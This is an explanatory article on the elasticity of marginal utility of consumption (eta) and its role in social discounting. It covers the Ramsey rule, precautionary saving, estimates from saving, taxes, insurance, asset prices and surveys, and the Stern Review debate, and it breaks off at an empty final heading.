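# Estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility of consumption

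## What eta measures and how it enters the discount rate

The elasticity of marginal utility of consumption, usually written as the Greek letter eta (η), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Consumption includes everything people use or enjoy that has a price or could be given one, such as food, housing and clean air. A hundred dollars matters more to a person living on $1,000 a year than to a person living on $100,000, and eta measures how much more.

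Governments need η to compare costs today with benefits decades away, because the people who receive the benefits will probably be richer than the people who pay. Economists also use it to explain how households save, insure themselves and price risky assets. Estimates from these fields run from below 1 to above 10.

### Definition

Write U(C) for utility, the well-being that a person gets from consumption C. Marginal utility, U′(C), is the well-being that one more unit adds, and U″(C) is the rate at which marginal utility changes as consumption rises. Then

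η = −C·U″(C)/U′(C).

η is the percentage fall in marginal utility when consumption rises by 1%. U″ is negative because each further unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, so the minus sign in the formula makes η positive.

In principle η could differ between rich and poor. Most applied work takes it to be constant, which leaves one family of functions, isoelastic utility:

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln C when η = 1.

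This form is attractive mainly because it keeps the algebra simple. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, a review of research on discounting, call it essentially arbitrary from an ethical point of view. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, suspects that assuming a constant η causes many of the ethical puzzles in the field.

With isoelastic utility, the marginal utility of consumption C is C^(−η), so an extra dollar for someone k times as rich is worth k^(−η) times as much. At η = 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich and a tenth as much for someone ten times as rich. These fractions fall to a quarter and a hundredth at η = 2, and to an eighth and a thousandth at η = 3.

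Dasgupta shows how strong these judgments are by comparing two people who live on $360 and $36,000 a year. At η = 1, a 1% loss is equally bad for both. At η = 2, a 1% loss for the poor person is as bad as a 50% loss for the rich one. Dasgupta expects some people, but perhaps not many, to find this trade-off reasonable. At η = 3, the equivalent loss for the rich person is 93%, which would leave them with $2,520.

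The value of η also determines whether utility has an upper limit. When η is 1 or less, there is no limit, so enough extra consumption can produce any amount of extra well-being. When η exceeds 1, utility approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. At η = 2, for example, U(C) = −1/C, and doubling a person's consumption delivers half of the well-being that they could ever gain from further consumption. At η = 3, doubling delivers three quarters of it. The ceiling matters little in deciding whether to build a railway, but it matters a lot in models used to weigh enormous wealth against a risk of extinction.

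### The Ramsey rule

The standard approach to comparing consumption at different dates adds up utility over time, with a weight that falls at a rate δ per year, called pure time preference. An analyst may set δ above zero to give well-being less weight merely because it comes later, or to account for the chance that nobody will be left to enjoy it.

Now suppose that society gives up one unit of consumption this year and gets 1 + r units next year. The loss of utility is U′(C₀). Each unit next year adds U′(C₁)/(1 + δ), seen from today. The trade leaves total welfare unchanged when

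U′(C₀) = (1 + r)·U′(C₁)/(1 + δ).

The r that solves this equation is the social discount rate on consumption. If consumption per person grows at the rate g, isoelastic utility makes U′(C₀)/U′(C₁) equal to (1 + g)^η, and therefore

1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives

r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule, which is exact in continuous time and approximate for yearly steps. It is named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save.

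The British government sets its discount rate this way. Its guidance uses δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, which gives 2.5%, and adds 1% for risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended raising η to 1.25 and lowering g to 1.5%.

The derivation works only for changes that are small relative to total consumption. A project large enough to alter how rich future people will be changes g itself. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that an analyst then has to add up utilities directly under each alternative. η still matters in that calculation because it determines the shape of U.

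In the rule, η multiplies g, so its effect depends on the sign of growth. When consumption grows, later people are richer, and a higher η means that an extra unit benefits them less, which raises the discount rate and lowers the weight on the future. When consumption shrinks, later people are poorer, so greater aversion to inequality (a higher η) lowers the discount rate and gives them more weight. In Dasgupta's example, δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption falls by 1% a year, so the discount rate is −2% and a unit of consumption next year is worth more than a unit now. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa did have negative growth between 1970 and 2000.

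By contrast, a higher rate of pure time preference, δ, always lowers the weight on later people, even if they are worse off. A high η therefore does not imply indifference to the future.

### An example over 200 years

Small differences in η have very large effects over long periods. If consumption per person grows at 1.5% a year, compounded continuously, it will reach e³, or about 20, times today's level in 200 years. The table gives the value of one extra unit of consumption at that time, measured in units of today's consumption and before applying any δ. The last column is for a decline of 0.5% a year, which would reduce consumption to about 37% of today's level over the same period.

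| η | Growth of 1.5% a year | Decline of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1/90 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1/400 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1/8,100 | 20 |

Raising η from 1 to 3 cuts the value of a benefit in the growing world by a factor of about 400. Adding a pure time preference rate (δ) of 0.5% would divide every figure in the table by a further 2.7, so the 1/20 at η = 1 would become about 1/55.

Small errors in η or g thus compound into large errors in the value placed on the far future. Partly for this reason, Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to stop using a schedule of discount rates beyond about 125 years and to analyse welfare explicitly instead.

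### Uncertain growth and precautionary saving

So far growth has been a certainty. Suppose instead that the yearly growth of log consumption follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each year is independent of the last. Next year's marginal utility, as a multiple of today's, then has an expected value of e^(−ημ + ½η²σ²). Putting this into the same trade between now and later gives

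r = δ + ημ − ½η²σ².

The last term lowers the discount rate because bad outcomes raise the value of an extra unit of future consumption by more than good outcomes reduce it. Suppose η = 2 and consumption will either double or halve with equal probability. An extra unit will be worth a quarter of what it is worth now if consumption doubles, and four times as much if it halves. The average is 2.125, so a unit saved for the future is worth more than twice a unit today, even though the average growth of log consumption is zero. Economists call the resulting motive precautionary saving.

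Ordinary fluctuations in growth lower the yearly rate only slightly. Millner and Heal report a mean growth rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 3.6%, which the economist Christian Gollier drew from studies of Western countries. With η = 2, the ημ term is 4% and the precautionary term subtracts only about 0.26 percentage points. But the effect compounds over 200 years. With the same standard deviation, the weight on future consumption in the 200-year example rises from 1/400 to about 1/240 at η = 2, and from 1/8,100 to about 1/2,500 at η = 3.

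The precautionary term contains the square of η, so it eventually grows faster than the ημ term as η rises. A higher η therefore raises the discount rate only until η reaches μ/σ². This threshold is about 15 with Gollier's figures, well above most estimates of η, but it would be only 2 if the standard deviation were 10%.

Two departures from the simple model make precaution more important. The first is persistence, where a bad year makes further bad years more likely. In the version in Groom and Maddison's *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (2018), if half of a shock to growth carries over from each year to the next, the variance of those shocks counts four times as much in the very long run, and discount rates fall as the horizon lengthens. The second is the chance of rare, deep slumps, which are very unlikely under a normal distribution. Freeman and Groom recommend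 subtracting 0.5 percentage points from the British rate to account for these slumps.

(Some works, including Groom and Maddison's, also write the precautionary term as ½η(η + 1)σ². They pair it with the growth rate of expected consumption, μ + ½σ², in place of μ, and the result is the same.)

### Inequality, time and risk

The standard model uses a single function U, which analysts add up across people, across years and, weighting by probability, across possible futures. As Greaves explains, η therefore measures three conceptually distinct attitudes.

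One is aversion to inequality between people alive at the same time, as in the comparison of incomes of $360 and $36,000.

Eta also measures aversion to uneven consumption over time. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives g = (r − δ)/η, where g is how fast people plan for their consumption to grow when the real interest rate is r. If r rises by one percentage point, planned growth rises by 1/η points, a response economists call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The increase is half a point at η = 2 but only a tenth of a point at η = 10, so people with such a high η want almost the same growth path whatever interest they can earn.

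η also measures aversion to risk. At η = 1, a person facing an even chance of consuming $50 or $150, an average of $100, would accept a certain $87 instead. That amount falls to $75 at η = 2, $67 at η = 3 and about $54 at η = 10.

It is not obvious that these attitudes should have the same strength. Greaves thinks a person can coherently mind risk rather little and inequality a great deal. Someone might also object to inequality between neighbours because of envy or social exclusion, neither of which arises between people who live a century apart. Groom and Maddison cite an earlier description of the three concepts as "siblings, not triplets", meaning that they are related but not numerically identical. Some models use separate parameters. The best known, by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, lets aversion to risk differ from aversion to uneven consumption over time.

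An argument for treating aversion to risk and aversion to inequality as the same goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If you had to choose between societies without knowing which person you would be, the distribution of income would be a lottery, and your aversion to inequality would simply be your aversion to risk. But this argument is about how an impartial person ought to choose, and it does not show that people's actual attitudes to risk and inequality coincide. The standard model assumes that they are equal, but whether they are is an empirical question.

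The answer matters in practice because the three attitudes can favour opposite decisions. In Greaves's example of climate change, aversion to unevenness over time counts against spending now to benefit a richer future. But many of the victims of climate change will be poor, perhaps poorer than those who pay to prevent it, and the damage might be worst in futures that go badly overall. In that case, aversion to inequality and aversion to risk both count in favour of spending. If a single η represents all three attitudes, raising it strengthens the considerations on both sides, so the net effect is hard to guess.

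### Inferring eta or choosing it

One way to estimate η is to infer it from what people do: how they save, what insurance they buy, what taxes their governments levy. The other is to judge which value is right by working out what each implies and rejecting those whose implications seem unacceptable. In a simple test from Millner and Heal, a dollar is taken from one person and given to another who consumes half as much, but part of it is lost on the way. The transfer does good if the share lost is below 1 − 2^(−η). Someone who would accept a loss of at most a quarter is committed to an η of about 0.4, while a limit of three quarters implies an η of 2.

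Part of the case for inferring η from citizens' behaviour is democratic, because a government that does so is not imposing its advisers' views. Dasgupta has some sympathy with this argument. But Greaves points out that people acting on a certain value does not by itself show that they, or anyone else, should. Inferring η from saving raises a particular difficulty, because a person who saves for retirement moves consumption between parts of their own life, while climate policy moves it between different people. Dasgupta notes that the standard formula treats these as the same problem, and doubts that behaviour in one is a sound guide to the other.

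Ethical reasoning avoids that difficulty, but people can still disagree widely about the answer, as the transfer test shows. The dispute over the 2006 Stern Review of climate economics was partly about whose judgment should determine η. The appropriate method depends on the use. To predict how interest rates will respond when people expect faster growth, an economist needs the η that savers act on, whatever its ethical merits. To decide how much people today should give up for later generations, a government also needs a reason to think that the savers' value is right.

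## Estimates from saving, taxes, insurance and asset prices

### Saving and the interest rate

Most estimates of η come from data on how households spread their spending over time. Since an extra percentage point of real interest should raise planned consumption growth by 1/η points, economists run the regression

growth of ln C = a + b·r + error

and take 1/b as their estimate of η. The coefficient b is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The method takes its name from the Euler equation, the condition that a household with the best possible plan cannot gain by moving a little spending from one period to another.

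Groom and Maddison ran this regression on British quarterly data from 1975 to 2011. They left out durable goods and used the Bank of England's base rate, less inflation, as r. Their b was 0.631, which gives an η of 1.58 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.99. Earlier British studies had often found that b shifted over time, perhaps because of the oil shocks and financial deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s. Groom and Maddison found no sign of a shift when they split their data at 1993.

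American data point to a much higher η. Expected real returns on shares, Treasury bills and savings accounts rose and fell after the Second World War, but consumption growth changed little. Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, concluded that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, b, was unlikely to be much above 0.1 and might well be zero. Since η is the inverse of b, that would put η at about 10 or higher.

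Part of the disagreement is statistical. The model uses the interest rate households expected, but economists usually see only the rate they got. News such as a sudden boom changes both consumption and returns, so a simple regression cannot separate households' reaction to the news from their planned response to the expected rate. The usual remedy is to keep only the part of r that past data, such as earlier inflation and interest rates, could have predicted. Economists call these predictors instruments. Weak instruments, which predict r poorly, can badly bias the estimates and make the confidence intervals misleading.

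Yogo (2004), in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution When Instruments Are Weak*, explained why two ways of estimating η from interest rates disagree. An economist can regress consumption growth on the interest rate to estimate 1/η, or regress the interest rate on consumption growth to estimate η directly. The two should agree in a large sample with good instruments. But American quarterly data for 1947–1998 had produced an interval of −0.14 to 0.28 for 1/η, which implies an η above about 3.6, and an interval of −0.73 to 2.14 for η itself. Yogo traced the contradiction to the direct estimate, which depends on predicting consumption growth from past data. Past data hardly predict consumption growth, though they predict interest rates fairly well. Using methods that stay valid with weak instruments, Yogo found that 1/η was below 0.5, and so η was above 2, in quarterly data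 from all eleven rich countries studied. Gomes and Paz reproduced Yogo's figures exactly in 2011 but raised doubts about robustness.

Yogo's quarterly British data from 1970 to 1999 gave a 1/η of 0.17, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.43. Groom and Maddison's estimate of 0.631 is well outside that interval. Weak instruments may not fully explain the difference, because Groom and Maddison got almost the same estimate with instruments as without them. The two studies also cover different years, and Yogo's British figures include durable goods. Yogo's annual British data from 1921 to 1994 gave a wider interval of 0.01 to 0.70, which includes 0.631.

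Another problem is selective reporting. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates of 1/η from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant ones, which raises the average by about 0.5. After correction, the average for studies of national aggregates is zero, and Havranek's best guess for the whole literature is about one third, or an η of 3. A bias of 0.5 would turn a true 1/η of 0.33 into 0.83, making an η of 3 look like 1.2.

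Consumption can respond weakly to interest rates even if people do not strongly dislike uneven consumption. A household that cannot borrow and has no savings spends its income whatever the interest rate is, so the regression will wrongly estimate a very high η for it. Consistent with this explanation, Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, found stronger responses in rich countries and in countries where more people own shares.

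British lenders charge a distinctly higher interest rate once a loan exceeds certain fractions of the home's value. Many buyers borrow just below these thresholds, putting down a larger deposit and consuming less now in return for lower payments later. Economists can use the number who do so to estimate how willing buyers are to make that trade. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* puts the average 1/η at about 0.1, so η is near 10, and the result holds up when the model allows for limits on borrowing.

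### Income tax schedules

A tax schedule implies a value of η if it makes every taxpayer give up the same amount of well-being. John Stuart Mill defended this principle, equal sacrifice, in 1848. For a person with income Y who pays tax T, it requires

U(Y) − U(Y − T) = k,

with the same k for everyone. Now let income rise slightly. The taxpayer keeps a fraction 1 − m of the increase, where m is the marginal tax rate, so k stays the same only if U′(Y) = (1 − m)·U′(Y − T). Writing a for the average tax rate, T/Y, isoelastic utility turns this into 1 − m = (1 − a)^η, and therefore

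η = ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − a).

If someone pays 20% of their income in tax and 30% on the last pound, the implied η is ln 0.7/ln 0.8, or 1.6. If the marginal rate were 40%, η would be 2.3. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal and η is 1, because at that value losing a given percentage of income reduces well-being by the same amount for rich and poor.

Groom and Maddison applied the formula to 134 income groups in British tax data from 2000 to 2010. Weighting each group by its number of taxpayers, they estimated η at 1.515, with a standard error of 0.047. Without the weights, the estimate falls to 1.27. Very rich people have an average tax rate close to their marginal rate, which pushes their implied η towards 1, and an unweighted regression counts a small group of them as heavily as a group of millions. The choice of taxes matters less, as dropping National Insurance, a payroll contribution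 much like an income tax, raises the weighted estimate to 1.63.

The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption that governments set taxes to equalise sacrifice is doubtful. The best argument for the estimates is that politicians must defend tax rates to voters, so the rates should partly reflect public attitudes to inequality. But politicians also want to avoid discouraging work and to please interest groups. People who earn less than the tax-free allowance pay no income tax and so make no sacrifice. Equal sacrifice also conflicts with the Ramsey rule's goal of maximising total well-being. If taxes did not affect how much people worked, a government with that goal would raise all its revenue from the richest, who would miss the money least.

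No one can test the assumption directly either, because measuring sacrifice requires a utility function and hence a value of η. The standard error of 0.047 reflects only how closely the British schedule fits the formula, and doesn't allow for the chance that the formula measures something other than attitudes to inequality. For a worker on average pay, the implied η fell substantially after the Second World War, when the gap between marginal and average tax rates narrowed. A change in attitudes could have produced this fall, but so could postwar politics.

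### Food and insurance

Groom and Maddison also tried two less common methods. The first uses demand for food. If the benefit of food does not depend on what else a household buys, η is roughly the percentage response of food purchases to income divided by their response to price. This gave 3.57 for Britain, but with a standard error of 2.19 the estimate is compatible with almost any value in the literature. The second method uses demand for insurance. In the model, a household insures a fraction 1 − λ/η of its wealth, where λ is the proportion by which premiums exceed expected claims. If λ is 30%, a household insures 70% of its wealth when η = 1 and 85% when η = 2. British data on premiums and claims gave an η of 2.19, with a standard error of 0.24. The regression used only about ten observations and assumed that the probability of a claim never changed.

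### Share and bond returns

Shares tend to do badly when consumption is low, which is when people most need the money. Investors who dislike risk will therefore hold shares only if they return more on average than safe bonds. In the standard model the extra return, or equity premium, is approximately

η × (correlation of share returns with consumption growth) × (standard deviation of share returns) × (standard deviation of consumption growth).

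In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott compared this prediction with American data for 1889–1978. After inflation, shares had returned about 7% a year and safe short-term debt a little under 1%, a premium of about 6 percentage points. The table shows what the standard model predicts from round numbers close to the historical ones: a standard deviation of 17% for share returns, a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 3.6% for consumption growth, and a correlation of 0.4 between the two. The safe rate comes from the formula r = δ + ημ − ½η²σ² with δ = 0.

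| η | Predicted equity premium | Predicted safe interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 13.5% |
| 25 | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| American record | about 6% | about 1% |

At η = 2, the predicted equity premium is less than a tenth of the actual one, a gap known as the equity premium puzzle. Matching the actual premium takes an η of about 25. A person with that η would accept a certain $51.50 in place of an even chance of consuming $50 or $150. Even if share returns and consumption growth were perfectly correlated, η would have to be about 10.

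Raising η to fit the premium can make the predicted safe interest rate too high. When consumption is growing, people with a high η want to borrow against their richer future, and only a high interest rate will stop them. The economist Philippe Weil named this the risk-free rate puzzle in 1989. At η = 10 the predicted safe rate is 13.5%. As η rises further, precautionary saving eventually brings the rate back down, and at an η of about 30 the predicted premium and safe rate are both roughly right. But a rise of one percentage point in expected growth would then raise the safe rate by 30 percentage points, which does not happen in any economy.

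The risk-free rate puzzle is mild at ordinary values of η but persists, since even η = 2 implies a risk-free rate well above the historical one. Groom and Maddison, whose figures imply a British discount rate of 4.5%, point out that this gap matters only if the discount rate is supposed to predict market interest rates. The Treasury's rate is meant to guide public decisions, so it can differ from the market's without being wrong.

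One reply to both puzzles is that the standard model wrongly ties two attitudes together. Epstein–Zin preferences separate them. Write A for relative risk aversion, and keep η for aversion to uneven consumption over time. A person first reduces next year's uncertain prospects, V′, to the certain level that they would find equally good:

M = (E[V′^(1−A)])^(1/(1−A)).

They then combine M with this year's consumption, using η:

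V = [(1 − β)·C^(1−η) + β·M^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)), where β = 1/(1 + δ).

When A = η, this ranks prospects exactly as the standard model does. If each year's growth is independent of the last, the equity premium depends on A but not on η, and the safe rate becomes δ + ημ − ½(A + Aη − η)σ². With A = 10 and η = 1.5, the predicted safe rate drops from 13.5% to about 1.5%, but the predicted premium stays at 2.4%. Separating the two attitudes therefore explains the low safe rate, but explaining the return on shares still requires very high risk aversion.

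The separation also changes how to read the saving estimates. Hall noted that a weak response to interest rates does not contradict any common belief about consumers, but near-infinite risk aversion is incompatible with the risks they willingly take. He therefore treated the estimates as evidence about attitudes to time and drew no conclusions about risk from them.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that measure risk aversion separately. After they corrected for publication bias, the average was 1 in economics journals and between 2 and 7 in finance journals. A 2022 version of the paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, gave uncorrected averages of 7.5 and 45. Researchers who build models most often set risk aversion at 10, and many simply cite Mehra and Prescott, who had suggested 10 as a reasonable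 upper limit. Researchers favour large estimates both of risk aversion and of the response of saving to interest rates. In the standard model, the first implies a high η and the second a low one, so publication bias pushes estimates of η in opposite directions in the two literatures.

The other main reply keeps a single, moderate η but changes the assumed risks. The economists Thomas Rietz and Robert Barro argued that investors fear rare disasters, such as wars and depressions, which may be missing from a country's recent record. Suppose η is 4 and the earlier figures also include a 1% chance each year that consumption falls by 40% and shares lose 70% of their value. Marginal utility in the disaster is then 0.6^(−4) times its normal level, or almost eight times, so investors strongly prefer assets that keep their value in a disaster to assets that collapse. The predicted premium rises to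 about 5.5% and the predicted safe rate falls below 1%.

This explanation fits the data with an η that many people would find reasonable, but nobody can measure the probability of such a disaster precisely. If η were 3, a probability of nearly 2% would explain the premium about as well. Asset prices therefore cannot determine η without independent knowledge of the risks investors fear.

### Pooled estimates

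Groom and Maddison averaged their British estimates with one from happiness surveys and obtained 1.53, with an interval of 1.44 to 1.61. They weighted each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error, which gives the shares in the last column.

| Method | η | Standard error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 2000–2010 | 1.52 | 0.05 | 85% |
| Income tax, since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 | 1% |
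| Saving | 1.58 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Food demand | 3.57 | 2.19 | under 0.1% |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Happiness surveys | 1.32 | 0.17 | 7% |

The pooled figure gives most of its weight to the recent tax estimate, so its narrow interval depends on the equal-sacrifice assumption being right. Leaving that estimate out barely changes the average, which becomes 1.60, but more than doubles the uncertainty, with an interval of 1.38 to 1.82.

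Groom and Maddison also tested whether all six estimates could reflect a single η. They could not reject this at the 5% level, but the p-value was 0.076, so differences this large would arise about one time in thirteen if η were the same. The insurance estimate accounts for about three quarters of the discrepancy. The test is weak evidence that attitudes to risk, time and inequality coincide, especially because the saving estimate could have been much higher with Yogo's data.

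In *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) pooled 1,711 British and American estimates from 158 studies and found a mean of 1.61, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.05. But 1,691 of the estimates come from saving models, and all but one of the saving studies come from the collection assembled by Havranek and colleagues. The agreement with Groom and Maddison is therefore mainly between estimates from one country's tax schedule and estimates from the saving literature, in which Havranek found heavy selective reporting. Acland and Greenberg consider a strong bias unlikely, partly because more than half of the saving estimates in their data are statistically insignificant.

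The estimates they average also differ by publication date, with a mean of 1.89 in twentieth-century studies and 1.11 in later ones. The gap is nearly three times its standard error before they control for country, method and type of data, but is not significant afterwards. They recommend 1.6 for policy, with 1.2 and 2.0 as alternatives, all of which are above the mean of the newer studies.

Most of the saving studies estimate 1/η, so their average η depends on whether one inverts the results before or after averaging them. Suppose one study finds a 1/η of 0.25 and another finds 1. Their mean is 0.625, which gives an η of 1.6. Inverting each result first gives 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. Inverting first always gives a larger η when the estimates are positive and differ. Acland and Greenberg invert first. Inverting the mean 1/η that Havranek and colleagues report for the United States gives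 1.68, which is close to Acland and Greenberg's own 1.61, but they regard this as largely a coincidence.

Inversion causes worse problems when estimates of 1/η are near zero, as many are. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 both mean that households barely respond to interest rates, but they invert to 100 and −100. Weighting by precision keeps such extremes from dominating the pooled estimate of η, but biases it downwards, because the standard error of η is approximately the standard error of 1/η multiplied by η². If two studies estimate 1/η as 1 and 0.1 with equal precision, their estimates of η are 1 and 10, and the estimate of 1 gets 10,000 times the weight. A pooled η of 1.6 is therefore compatible with many studies finding almost no response to interest rates.

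## Estimates from surveys, expert opinion and ethical argument

### Hypothetical choices

Researchers who infer η from behaviour have to guess what people expected, what risks they saw and whether they could borrow. Surveys avoid this by describing a choice in full and asking people what they would do.

The economists Robert Barsky, Miles Kimball and colleagues made this approach respectable in 1997 by asking people to choose between a job that guarantees their current income for life and one that offers an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. With isoelastic utility, a person whose η is 2 is indifferent between the two, so anyone who refuses the gamble has an η above 2. Further questions vary the possible loss. For example, someone who would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their income has an η below 1.

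The average in that study was about 12. The wording of the question probably inflated it, because the safe job was also the respondent's current job, and people tend to stick with what they know. In later versions of the question, the respondent has to move for medical reasons and choose between two new jobs.

Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, used the newer wording and added questions about inequality and time. They asked 278 Americans all the questions in 2005 and asked 207 of the same people again six months later, which let them estimate how much of the variation in answers was random error.

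| Attitude | Choice | η |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, large stakes | A safe income, or an even chance of doubling it or losing part of it | mean 6.6, median about 5 |
| Risk, smaller stakes | The same, with a possible gain of 20% | mean 24.4 |
| Inequality | $1,000 for one family, or more for a family with twice the income | mean 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Time | Pay $200 now, or more in a year when your income has doubled | median about 0.6 |

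In the inequality question, a person who thinks that $4,000 would mean as much to the richer family as $1,000 would to the poorer one has an η of 2. A person who thinks it would take $8,000 has an η of 3. The survey first asked the question about time with income unchanged, to separate pure time preference from η. If δ is zero, someone with an η of 0.6 would pay up to about $300 next year to avoid paying $200 now, and someone with an η of 2 would pay up to $800.

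Framing affects the answers. A person with an η of 24.4 would refuse an even chance of gaining 20% or losing 3% of lifetime income, yet the same people accepted much larger risks when the prize was a doubled income, so no constant η fits both answers. In questions about inequality, people favoured whichever family had an income like their own, so the average η was 3.0 when that family was the poorer of the two and 2.3 when it was the richer.

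But framing does not easily explain how the answers varied from person to person. Two versions of the inequality question gave different averages but ranked people in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.84, and the correlation between the two risk questions was 0.87. Attitudes to risk and inequality had a correlation of only about 0.3, and attitudes to time were almost unrelated to either. If each person had a single η that the wording pushed up or down, people with a high value on one attitude would have high values on all three.

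The sample was small, and someone who misread a question the same way twice would appear to have a stable preference. But a much larger survey had broadly similar results. Helgeson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, asked more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality between places and inequality over time, and found that the three attitudes were only weakly correlated. They concluded that people's attitudes to risk or to inequality between places may be a poor guide to how they weigh consumption over time.

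Venmans and Groom (2021) found both effects in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, when they asked people to choose between public projects affecting air pollution, forests and soil. Average η was 2.9 for inequality between people at the same time. For inequality over time, it was 1.4 if the environment was improving and 2.0 if it was getting worse. The standard model cannot account for the difference between 1.4 and 2.0, since in that model η does not depend on the direction of change.

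Surveys therefore give fairly good evidence that the three attitudes differ, but much weaker evidence of how strong each one is. The median of 0.6 for time is especially doubtful, because it is far below most estimates from actual saving and because the question is hard to answer. People have to imagine how much they would miss $200 after their income had doubled.

### Reported happiness

Other surveys ask people how happy or satisfied they are, and researchers estimate the η that best fits how their answers rise with income. η is 1 if every doubling of income adds the same number of points, and higher if each doubling adds less than the one before.

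Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The marginal utility of income*, estimated the elasticity from six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. At that value, each doubling of income adds about a sixth less happiness than the previous doubling.

The calculation assumes that reported happiness rises linearly with utility, so that moving from 8 to 9 is as large a gain as moving from 3 to 4. If people hesitate to give very high scores, a step near the top would represent a larger gain in utility. Reported happiness would then level off faster than utility, and the estimate of η would be too high. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

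The surveys agree closely, but their agreement cannot test an assumption they all share. Happiness may also depend on being richer than one's neighbours, which economic growth cannot offer to everyone. Even a perfect estimate would describe only how much good money does for people at different incomes. Giving extra priority to the badly off, beyond the fact that money does more for them, requires a higher η.

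### Experts and governments

For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues wrote in 2014 to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals and asked what parameter values an international organisation should use for projects lasting more than a century. The 173 who gave an η recommended 1.35 on average. The median and the most common answer were both 1, and answers ranged from 0 to 5.

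It is unclear which attitude the experts had in mind, though Drupp and colleagues think the setting would have led most of them to consider inequality over time, not risk. The experts also relied little on their own figures when recommending a discount rate. Putting each expert's δ, η and g into the Ramsey rule gives an average rate of 3.5%, but the experts recommended 2.3% on average. An expert's η alone was not significantly related to the rate they recommended. Many experts commented that the simple rule leaves out uncertainty or the growing scarcity of natural goods, and those who did tended to recommend lower rates. The value η = 1 may be popular partly because it makes utility logarithmic, which is convenient to work with.

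Governments have mostly chosen values between 1 and 2. The British Treasury uses 1 in its discount rate, but in the 2022 edition of its guidance it used 1.3, taken from the happiness research, to weight costs and benefits for people on different incomes. At 1.3, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the typical income as for someone on the typical income, compared with twice as much at η = 1. Freeman and Groom proposed 1.25 for discounting, which would almost remove the inconsistency between the Treasury's two values. In France, an official report of 2005 combined an η of 2 with a δ of 1% and growth of 1.5% to reach a discount rate of 4%.

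US regulatory guidance adopted an η of 1.4 for income weights in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered that it be withdrawn and the 2003 version reinstated. The 2003 version bases its discount rates of 3% and 7% on returns on bonds and private capital, so it does not require η.

### The dispute over the Stern Review

The Stern Review, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, called for strong, immediate cuts in emissions at a cost of about 1% of world output a year. It used an η of 1 and a δ of 0.1%. This δ represented the yearly chance of human extinction, equivalent to a risk of nearly 10% per century. The American economist William Nordhaus had long recommended modest cuts at first and deeper ones later, using the same η but a δ of 3%.

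Dasgupta agreed with Stern about δ. With a δ of 2% a year, a common choice among economists, the well-being of people 35 years from now counts half as much as our own, and Dasgupta saw no good way to justify that. But he thought an η of 1 showed too little concern for inequality between generations, and suggested 2 to 3, or perhaps more. Martin Weitzman of Harvard preferred a δ of 2%, an η of 2 and a growth rate of 2%, which together give a discount rate of 6%.

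The table compares these positions using the Review's growth forecast of 1.3% a year. It includes the position of William Cline, who in 1992 reached conclusions much like Stern's.

| | δ | η | Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249 |
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95% | $145 |
| Dasgupta | 0.1% | 2 to 3 | 2.7% to 4.0% | $70 to $20 |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | $15 |
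| Weitzman | 2% | 2 | 4.6% | $11 |

Stern and Nordhaus differed by a factor of 17 over the value of a benefit a century away, entirely because they used different values of δ. In *Accounting for well-being*, a 2006 comment on the Review, Dasgupta reports a more direct comparison. The estimated damage from an extra ton of carbon was about $13 in Nordhaus's climate model and about $310 in the Review. When Nordhaus ran his model with Stern's δ and left η at 1, the figure rose to about $150.

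Even so, a difference in η could have produced almost the same disagreement. Raising Stern's η from 1 to 3 takes the discount rate from 1.4% to 4.0%, close to Nordhaus's, without giving people less weight merely because they live later. This would not necessarily justify spending less on climate change, because a higher η also gives more weight to disasters and to poor victims. Dasgupta complained that the Review had not tested which effect was larger.

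### The saving test

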